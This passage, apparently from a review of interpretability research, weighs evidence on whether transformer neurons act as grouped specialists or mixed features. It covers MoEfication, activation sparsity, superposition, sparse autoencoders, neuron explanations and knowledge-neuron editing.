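With a threshold of 0.001, only about 0.1% of random groups should pass the test, but a quarter of random groups pass for semantic functions in T5. The test assumes that each function's best neurons are placed independently, but in a trained model the same neurons are among the best for many semantic functions. A random group that contains a few of these neurons will look specialised. For semantics, therefore, most of the functional groups in T5 would have appeared under any grouping. The result for tasks is much stronger, because co-activation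 raises the share of groups that pass from 0.7% to 12.0%.

The concentration figures exaggerate the contrast because the researchers set the concentration to zero wherever they found no functional group, and these zeros lower the averages for random groups. A group that passes the test has, by definition, more than an even share of the best neurons.

They also ran the test for one function at a time, which avoids the problem of versatile neurons. Random groups then passed at the expected rate of 0.1%. Depending on the kind of function, 3.0% to 3.9% of the co-activation groups in T5 passed, as did 10.1% to 13.8% of the experts in Switch Transformer. So neurons with the same function cluster. But a T5 layer has 16 groups, so 3% or 4% is roughly one group per function for every two layers, and many of a function's best detectors lie outside these groups.

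### Disturbing the groups

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested whether T5 relies on these groups by adding random noise to the activations in its last four layers, where the neurons that best predicted the tasks were. For this test they split each layer into 96 groups instead of 16, ranked the groups by how well their neurons predicted the answers on four datasets, and disturbed the top-ranked ones. For comparison, they disturbed equal numbers of individual neurons, chosen either at random or for their high scores.

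When the researchers disturbed the top 10% of groups in those layers, about 3% of all groups in the model, average accuracy fell by nearly 30% and T5 did no better than guessing. Disturbing the same number of top-scoring single neurons did less harm, although their average score was higher. The researchers infer that the neurons in a group cooperate, and that a high-scoring neuron can't do much without the rest of its group.

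Cooperation would explain the result, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. Disturbing groups did more damage only when the noise affected more than 6% of the neurons. It also lowered accuracy on five datasets not used in the ranking, so these groups may matter for language tasks in general rather than for any particular function. The study did not disturb random groups, or test whether disturbing the groups for one task would harm another.

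The noise is also a problem because most of T5's neurons are inactive on most tokens. Noise with a variance of 4 activates every neuron in a group at once, even on tokens where the whole group would normally be inactive. The test therefore measures how much false signals from a group harm the model's performance, which could differ from how much losing the group's real signals would harm it.

The test on Switch Transformer was closer to an ablation. The researchers restricted which experts the router could use in the last four layers, and fine-tuned each version on 128 examples per task. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 73.23% with all the experts, 72.78% without the functional ones, and 74.45% with only the functional ones. Excluding the functional experts lowered the average by less than half a point, while the standard deviation between training runs was one to four points on most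 tasks. On two tasks, the model did better without the functional experts than with all the experts.

The comparison between the two restricted versions, which could use the same number of experts, is more favourable. The version with functional experts scored higher on all seven tasks, by 1.67 points on average. Functional experts seem to be somewhat better at their tasks, but the others can largely replace them after a little fine-tuning. Developers who want groups of experts that work alone can train for this. *EMO* (2026) makes all tokens in a document share a pool of experts, and the resulting subsets remain effective when only a small fraction of the experts is left.

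### When the groups form

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also trained both models from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 5,000. For each function, they ranked the neurons in each copy by score and compared the rankings in successive copies. They did the same for groups, using the average score of each group's neurons. The group rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 between successive copies after about 15% of training, whereas the neuron rankings took until about 75%. They conclude that, as a transformer trains, the function of each group stabilizes before the finer roles of its neurons.

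Some of this gap would appear with any groups, because an average over many neurons fluctuates less than a single neuron. The researchers tested random groups, which settled later than the real ones, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The T5 groups came from the end of training, yet the share of functional groups rose early and then stayed fairly level, so neurons that ended up in the same group already had related functions near the start. This is good evidence that related neurons cluster early. It is weaker evidence that groups acquire their functions before neurons do, because the measurements for groups and for neurons differ in how noisy they are. Zhou and colleagues report a similar pattern in newer MoE models, where the importance of individual neurons continued to shift during pre-training while that of whole experts looked stable.

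### Using the groups in fine-tuning

If trained models contain real groups, making the groups explicit might help a model learn new tasks. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, tested this with a method called Emergent MoE, or EMoE. They split one or two layers near the end of a trained model into 64 groups each, putting neurons with similar read vectors together. The average read vector of a group served as its router vector, so the method added no parameters. Each token used 16 or 32 of the groups. In the main experiments they fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which here trained small additions to the attention layers and left the feed-forward weights unchanged.

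The average score on eight language tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. Llama-30B, a much larger model, went from 56.18 to 57.11 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The comparison with random groups is clearer here than in MoEfication. On six tasks with BERT-Large, grouping similar neurons raised the average score by 0.92 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while random groups lowered it by 0.11. When the model used the groups that the router ranked lowest, the average fell by 0.48. Sparse computation alone therefore does not produce the gain. However, more than three quarters of the gain came from two of the six tasks, and on one of them, the small RTE dataset, the standard deviation across the three runs was about 1.6 points.

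Qiu and colleagues then tested when the groups help. Over nine tests, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 72.12 and fine-tuning with groups averaged 72.96. The higher score stayed the same when they merged the groups back into a dense layer afterwards. Splitting an ordinarily fine-tuned model into groups only for testing gave 72.14. The benefit therefore arises during training, and the finished model doesn't need the groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the groups hide neurons that would otherwise interfere with learning the new task. That would make the groups useful to engineers, but it is weak evidence that the model computes in groups.

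Converting too many layers also eliminates the gain. On four tasks, GPT2-XL averaged 78.87 with ordinary fine-tuning and 80.14 with EMoE in its usual form. Converting every second layer in the upper half of the model reduced the average to 79.36, and converting every second layer throughout reduced it to 78.17. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole network consists of natural groups, although groups based on read vectors may approximate the natural ones poorly, with errors that add up over many layers.

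### Why so few neurons are active

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) investigated where sparse activation comes from, and its results undermine the idea that sparsity is in itself evidence of a division of labour. Even if each token activates only 3% of a layer, the neurons may not have split the work among themselves.

At the start of T5-Base's training, about half the neurons were active, meaning their activation was above zero. This is expected with random weights, which produce positive and negative values equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7% were active, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. Image models with ReLU behaved similarly. Deeper models and wider models each had a smaller share of active neurons, though the wider models had more active neurons in total.

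Different tokens activate different neurons, as the group view requires, so the low average does not come from a layer using the same few neurons for every token. Li and colleagues checked how often each neuron was active over about 410,000 tokens. In the first layer, a few neurons were active about half the time, but 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and every neuron was active at least once. The other layers looked similar.

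The researchers then removed possible causes of the sparsity, one at a time, in an image classifier:

- **Random labels.** They replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels no longer described the images. Fewer than 10% of neurons were active in every layer.
- **Random images.** They replaced the images with random pixels, which have no structure to discover. Again, fewer than 10% were active in every layer.
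- **Unlimited random data.** They paired random images with random labels and never repeated a pair, so the model could not even memorise its examples. Some middle layers had between 10% and 20% of neurons active, and the first four layers were sparser than with real images.

In the last experiment there was no work to divide, but most neurons still became inactive. The cause may be somewhat different from that in a language model. When labels are unpredictable, the best strategy is to give the same answer to every image, and switching neurons off is one way to do that. Real data also seem to make some difference, because the deeper layers were less sparse with random images or fully random labels than with the original data.

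Li and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training process itself, and a short calculation shows how. Suppose that a network's output is f = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j after ReLU and the write vectors wⱼ are still random. Let y be the correct output and ½|f − y|² the loss. For an active neuron i, the loss changes with the activation at the rate

(f − y) · wᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ (wⱼ · wᵢ) − y · wᵢ

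Random write vectors with an average of zero are, on average, unrelated to each other and to y, so every term averages to zero except the one for j = i, which is aᵢ|wᵢ|². That term is positive, so reducing the activation tends to reduce the loss, whatever the data. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest improvement is to reduce its activation. Li and colleagues prove the same result for the loss function that language models use.

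The argument covers only the beginning of training, because the write vectors soon depend on the data. In T5, the share of active neurons nevertheless continued to fall for some time and then stayed low. A network can therefore become sparse before its neurons have learned anything to specialise in, so the number of active neurons is poor evidence that they specialise. Testing for specialisation requires looking at which neurons are active on which inputs, as Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did.

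Sparsity at least shows that a model can work with few neurons active at a time. Li and colleagues trained models that kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero. A T5 model with three billion parameters lost only about 0.3% in accuracy when it kept 128 activations per layer. An image classifier with the same limit matched the original on clean data. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, it reached 30.8% accuracy, compared with 25.4% for the original.

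### Sparsity in gated models

T5 and the image models in these experiments use ReLU, but the gated neurons of most current language models almost never have an activation of exactly zero. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) compares gated and ungated neurons in a single model. Exact zeros made up 86% of activations among the ungated neurons, which square the output of ReLU, compared with about one in 85 million among the gated neurons.

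Many gated activations, however, are small enough to ignore. In the paper's fully gated model, setting the smallest 50% of activations to zero raised the loss from 2.637 to 2.640. Setting the smallest 80% to zero raised it to 2.706, a noticeable deterioration. The model depends on more of its activations than T5 does, but not on all of them. Cheng and colleagues found similar results inside the experts of three MoE models.

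Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured this tolerance in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They kept only the largest activations, enough to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude, and set the rest to zero. They define critical sparsity as the highest proportion of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. It tended to rise with model size and varied considerably between tasks. For LLaDA-8B, which writes by filling in masked words over several passes, critical sparsity averaged 68% but ranged from 51% on one test of common sense to 83% on another. A Llama model of the same size tolerated fewer zeros.

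Another of their measurements casts doubt on whether this tolerance is evidence of specialists. They applied the same procedure to the vector that enters the layer and found that it tolerated about as many zeros as the gate values did, at least in models below roughly 30 billion parameters. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so nobody considers them specialists. If setting small values to zero does as little harm there as in the gates, tolerance of zeros can't identify specialists. The complete activations, which the layer computes by multiplying the gate by the up value, did tolerate more zeros than either. That may reflect something particular to neurons, or it may happen because a product of two numbers tends to be small when either number is small.

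### What conversion costs

T5 needed little retraining to work as groups of neurons, which is another indication that it was already close to having them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained only the routers, and T5-Large scored an average of 1.5 points lower across ten tasks when it computed 20% of its neurons. Light further training of the layers' second matrix, which contains the write vectors, reduced the drop to 0.3 points. The drop was also 0.3 points with an ideal router and no further training, so most of the initial drop came from the router's mistakes and not from the groups.

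BERT, an older model, uses the smooth function GELU in its neurons, so the researchers replaced GELU with ReLU and continued pre-training for 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original training. The loss returned close to its old level, and scores on SST-2 and MNLI each fell by 0.4 points. The converted model needed 30% to 40% of its neurons to keep 97% of its performance, a larger share than T5 needed.

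Zhang, Lin and colleagues also compared conversion with training an MoE model from scratch. They trained two small models of equal size on the same text, one dense and one with 64 experts, of which it used 32 at a time. The dense model had a loss of 2.88 before conversion to groups and 3.02 after, still lower than the MoE model's 3.09. At this scale, groups found after training worked better than experts the model had from the start. The researchers suspect that MoE models are harder to train, which would explain the result even if the dense model had no natural groups. The comparison also didn't include the dense model with random groups.

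Conversion cuts running time by less than the share of neurons it skips. T5-Large ran about twice as fast on a CPU, but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU, when it used a quarter of its feed-forward parameters. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that skipping small activations makes current gated models 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast in practice. They add that switching such models to ReLU often takes further training and may reduce their quality.

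The co-activation method does not carry over directly to gated models. Nearly every pair of neurons would count as active together on every token, so the score would need a threshold. Activations can also be negative, so two neurons that are always strongly active together would score near zero if their signs matched in half of the cases and differed in the other half. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues list the restriction to ReLU models as a limitation of their study. The evidence that neurons with the same function share co-activation groups in dense models therefore comes from T5, whose neurons differ in these respects from those of most models now in use.

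## The case that features, not neurons, are the units

The feature view may explain why a function's best detectors are often scattered across many groups. A network has more properties of text to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in superposition, with each neuron contributing to many of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when this would happen and tested the idea on very small networks. If real language models work the same way, a neuron is a poor candidate for an expert, because its activation mixes unrelated signals.

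### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures. The activation function tends to make features line up with neurons. But a layer with n neurons has only n perpendicular directions, so it can represent only n features that don't affect each other. It has far more directions that are almost perpendicular, and their number grows exponentially with n. A network that uses these directions can represent many more features, but they interfere with each other, so when one feature is active, the readings for others change slightly.

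The smallest useful example has three features and two dimensions. Give the features unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two different vectors is −½. The network stores the feature values x₁, x₂ and x₃ as a single vector, h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃, and later estimates each value as ReLU(vᵢ · h). For the first feature this gives

ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃)

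and the other two follow the same pattern. The table shows the results when each active feature has the value 1.

| Active features | Stored vector h | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ | Estimates after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the estimates are exact, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. With two equally strong features, each estimate is half the true value. With three, the vectors cancel and every estimate is zero. A strong feature can also hide a weak one. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.4, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.

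### Why rare features favour superposition

Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), and the squared errors then add up to ½. All three are active with probability p³, and the errors add up to 3. The expected error is therefore

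½ × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = (3/2)p²(1 + p)

The network could instead give two features perpendicular directions and ignore the third, always guessing its average value, p. The expected error is then p(1 − p). The two strategies have the same error at p = ⅓. At p = ½ the triangle's error is more than twice as large, but at p = 0.01 it is about 65 times smaller. Ignoring a feature causes error every time the feature occurs, whereas superposition causes error only when two features occur together, which is much less common if both are rare. Most properties of text are rare; Elhage and colleagues give the example that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

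Their trained networks behaved much as this calculation suggests. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when every feature was always active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the final ReLU never used superposition.

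The two dimensions in these networks are not neurons, because no activation function acts on them. So the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with five neurons on ten features. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. When they were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two together represented three features in a kind of binary code. Between 5% and 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

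That last arrangement resembles the group view, but the groups overlap. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. Methods such as MoEfication, which assign each neuron to only one group, could not recover this structure.

Another experiment helps explain why a polysemantic neuron can look like a specialist. The researchers trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from its main feature, while the other features produce weaker ones. Geva and colleagues examined only the strongest activations, where such a neuron would look most like a specialist.

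Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. They had to invent the features, and they chose how rare each one was.

### Probing language models with a few neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in real language models. They used probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. If k = 1 works well, one neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if the probe needs a larger k, the information is spread across several neurons.

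Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains over 11 billion sets of three. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that finds the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, and repeated the process. They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds).

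"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and facts about people.

They probed early layers for 21 compounds, such as *social security*, whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each, they found single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished the compound from other phrases containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to *prime factors*, but in a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

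Several such neurons can still identify a phrase together. The researchers found three neurons in one layer that all responded to *social security* but otherwise to different things. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Phrases suit superposition especially well because only one two-token phrase can end at any given token, so the features never coincide, as in the first row of the table above.

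The middle layers had neurons that looked much more like small experts. One responded to French text, another to patent documents, and a third to the word *return* in Go code but not in other programming languages. Ablating these neurons made predictions worse in the matching context and left other contexts nearly unchanged. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest model, which has about 524,000.

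Even here, Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about calling a neuron monosemantic. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text. Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

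Needing several neurons to detect a feature does not prove superposition either. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would need all three, but each would have a clear function. The compound-word neurons are stronger evidence for superposition because the researchers checked what else activated them.

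### Comparing features with neurons

To find features directly, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer and 512 ReLU neurons. Let a be the vector of the 512 activations for one token. The autoencoder approximates it as

a ≈ b + Σⱼ fⱼ(a) dⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, fⱼ(a) says how active feature j is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the total of the feature activations, so only a few features are active on any token. The autoencoder that the researchers studied most closely had 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

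Some of these features had no counterpart among the neurons. One that responded to Hebrew text had a correlation of only 0.1 with the most similar neuron, but the researchers found a feature that correlated with it at 0.92 in a second transformer trained from a different random start. Someone who studied only neurons would not have noticed that the model represented Hebrew separately.

To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the researchers rated both without knowing which was which. A unit scored higher if the rater had a confident explanation that fitted its activations and its effect on the next word. The researchers drew examples from across the whole range of activations, so that units were not judged only by their strongest ones. The rater made 412 ratings in all. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even guess what it represented. The median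 feature scored 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

In an automated version, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and then used it to judge which words the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The gap is large, but it comes from a tiny model, and one person on the research team did all the manual ratings. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because an autoencoder with eight features per neuron and a penalty on activity can give each feature a narrower role, which makes it easier to describe. This doesn't make the features wrong, but being easier to describe doesn't show that they are the units the model uses.

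The difference also appears in larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in 2024, using an autoencoder trained on the residual stream. 100 randomly chosen features were easier to interpret, on average, than 100 randomly chosen feed-forward neurons, and were also more specific. When the researchers inspected 50 of each by hand, the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

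### Labels that mislead

The single-neuron view draws much of its support from descriptions of what activates a neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that these descriptions can be unreliable. Among questions from Quora, unit 221 in BERT's last layer responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to historical events, often in sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded most strongly to people taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a clear but different function, and the average unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

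The researchers ran the same test on random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 80% for the units and 14% for sentences chosen at random. They suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

However, these units were coordinates of the vector that BERT outputs for each sentence, not feed-forward neurons. Those coordinates have no special status, so it is unsurprising that random directions did equally well. The experiment shows that a consistent pattern among the strongest activations in one body of text is weak evidence of a function, but it doesn't show that feed-forward neurons are meaningless.

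*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made it possible to label neurons on a large scale. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation alone. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI, which published the work, acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly.

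A neuron may score low only because its explanation is poor. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, so a current model would probably improve on these scores. A stricter test of the best explanations is more informative.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) took 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each neuron was active on text that fitted its explanation, and only on such text. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted the explanation activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the explanation, for an F1 of 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on *Wednesday* in one sentence but not on *Thursday* in another. Explanations with higher original scores did no better on this test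 (the correlation between the two measures was −0.1).

The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001".

The stricter test may be too strict in counting any activation above zero. A neuron that responded strongly to one thing and weakly to many others would do badly on it.

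Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their explanations implied. For example, if a set of neurons represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is", then replacing their activations with the ones they have for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answer no more often than random neurons, though the explanations helped somewhat for numbers.

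Neurons chosen by how well their measured activations tracked the concept did much better. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons produced 80% of the effect of replacing them all. So the model's neurons did represent the concept, but the labels were poor at identifying which ones. The researchers found no task in which replacing a single neuron's activation changed the answer. Changing an answer is a more demanding test than the one the French neuron met, since a neuron can improve many predictions slightly without determining any of them.

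### The reply from the neuron side

The contributions of the neurons sum exactly to the layer's output, an advantage no autoencoder has matched. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's approximation, they kept 79% of the feed-forward layer's improvement to prediction. An autoencoder with 131,072 features, 256 for each neuron, kept 94.5%. The features don't account for whatever the model does with the remainder.

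The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how many it is set to find. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, more did. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responded to strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting a feature can therefore reveal real distinctions, but it also means that an autoencoder doesn't settle how many units a layer has.

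Bricken and colleagues conjecture that shorter lists of features summarise an ideal, much longer list. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) offers an explanation based on neurons. Its method breaks a layer's activations into groups of neurons that contribute to a concept. The resulting features matched those of sparse autoencoders on tests of interpretability and were better for steering what a model wrote. The paper argues that splitting may reflect how the neurons work together, because the model represents more specific concepts by adding groups. On this account, the group view and the feature view are largely the same, provided that a neuron can belong to many groups.

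Autoencoders can also absorb one feature into another. A general feature, such as one for words beginning with S, stays inactive on a particular S word because a more specific feature for that word also encodes its first letter. The general feature then seems to have arbitrary exceptions.

A related method, the transcoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input using a wider set of sparse units, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) contends that many of these learned features are "neurons in disguise". It also reports that the features that change between training runs are mostly those that don't align with a neuron. If so, the most reproducible features that transcoders find were already available from the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces behaviours to small sets of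 neurons, and accordingly calls for new feature-finding methods to be compared with neurons.

### A model with known units

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model, so when features and neurons differ, it is hard to tell which are right. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer language model whose neurons could serve as the true features for comparison, and trained it on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations contribute to the output for each token.

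The researchers measured how interpretable the neurons were by having another model describe the text that activated each one most strongly, then use that description to tell text that activated the neuron from text that didn't. Accuracy averaged 0.866 over 100 neurons, compared with 0.605 in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 in a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 0.5. The researchers also inspected 20 neurons at several levels of activation, and each responded to something specific, such as mentions of loud noises or the lesson learned at the end of a story.

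This success is surprising because Bricken and colleagues had given up on the same approach. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which there are four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next word, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. Korznikov and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their layers were very wide and their stories very simple, in which case the result might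 not hold for ordinary text.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. For every neuron, they found the learned feature whose direction was closest to the neuron's write vector. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder recovered the read vectors less well, with an average of 0.564. With 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space, the average would be about 0.24. The transcoder still scored higher than the autoencoder when the researchers changed the number of active features and how they were selected.

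The autoencoder failed even though it reconstructed the layer's output well, with a normalised error of only 3.8%. It found a different list of directions that described the output almost as accurately, with the same number of features and the same sparsity. Accurate reconstruction from a few active features is therefore not enough to identify the units that did the computing. A defender of the feature view could reply that the neurons in this model aren't perfectly monosemantic either, so they may be an imperfect standard for judging the autoencoder. But the layer still produces its output from the eight write vectors, not from the autoencoder's directions.

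A second experiment with the same model supports the feature view. The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was concentrated in about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, which dealt with body parts, verbs after *they*, time expressions, and the words *again* and *in*. Each dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it drew on, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings.

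Compressing a wide layer of specialists into a narrow, dense layer produced the polysemantic neurons that superposition predicts, in a model trained on real sentences. But the dense layer learned from a layer that already had specialists. An ordinary language model learns directly from text, and the feature view holds only if such a model ends up approximating a wider, sparser layer that nobody has trained.

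## Whether a few neurons can explain and change behaviour

Even if most neurons mix several features, a few could still determine a particular answer. Researchers test this by finding the neurons that seem to matter most for a fact or a task, then suppressing or amplifying them. If those neurons are specialists, the answer should change while the model's other abilities stay intact. Researchers have found it much easier to show that the answer changes than to show that the other abilities stay intact.

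### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, which predicts missing words. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each neuron by its contribution to the right answer. Let āᵢ be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is set to a. The score is

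Attr(i) = āᵢ ∫₀¹ P′(αāᵢ) dα

The integral adds up the slope of P as the activation grows from zero to its normal value. Its exact value is P(āᵢ) − P(0), which is how much P would fall if this neuron alone were set to zero. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps.

For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact across 27,738 facts. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average for each type of fact was between two and five.

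Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their large activations changed the probability by less than 2%. The suppression test is not very independent, because the score used to select the neurons already measures the effect of setting each one to zero. A test on new text from the web is more informative. The neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on text that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on text that mentioned only the first half.

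Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared only 0.09. Some of these neurons therefore seem to be tied to a type of fact rather than a single fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues tried to erase a whole type by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. When they erased places of birth, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 107% for those facts and by 1.1% for other types. When they erased work locations, it rose by 141% for those facts, but also by 10.1% for other types.

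Replacing a fact was harder. The researchers subtracted the old answer's word vector from the write vectors of about four neurons and added the new answer's vector, multiplied by eight. The old answer disappeared in 48.5% of cases, but the new answer replaced it in only 34.4%. With random neurons, these figures were 4.7% and zero.

### Facts, grammar and editing

If these neurons store knowledge, the same search shouldn't work equally well for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to the agreement between words such as *these* and the nouns that follow them. In BERT, it found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron appeared in the results for every noun paired with *these* or *those*. Suppressing it also made other plural words less likely, including *both* and *several*,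 which the researchers had not used in the search.

However, suppression also made *scattered* less likely. This word isn't grammatically plural, but it usually comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together ("token expression patterns") rather than knowledge. Suppression also rarely changed BERT's answers, reversing its choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of test sentences. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which neuron editing produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

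They also tested ROME, a stronger method that changes many write vectors in one layer at once. It nearly always produced the intended answer to the edited prompt, but the change didn't extend to closely related prompts. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

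These results challenge the use of the word "knowledge" more than the idea of specialist neurons. A neuron that affects plural words in general has a more clearly defined function than most of the neurons that Dai, Dong and colleagues found for facts. But BERT almost always predicted the right word without the plural neuron, which is a stronger challenge to the single-neuron view.

Editing raises a separate problem, because a change in one place can override information held elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, recalled correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of the prompt, which made the correct answer less likely. They then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring feed-forward layers and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.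 Finally, they edited each fact at several layers and checked whether edits worked better where this procedure had located the fact.

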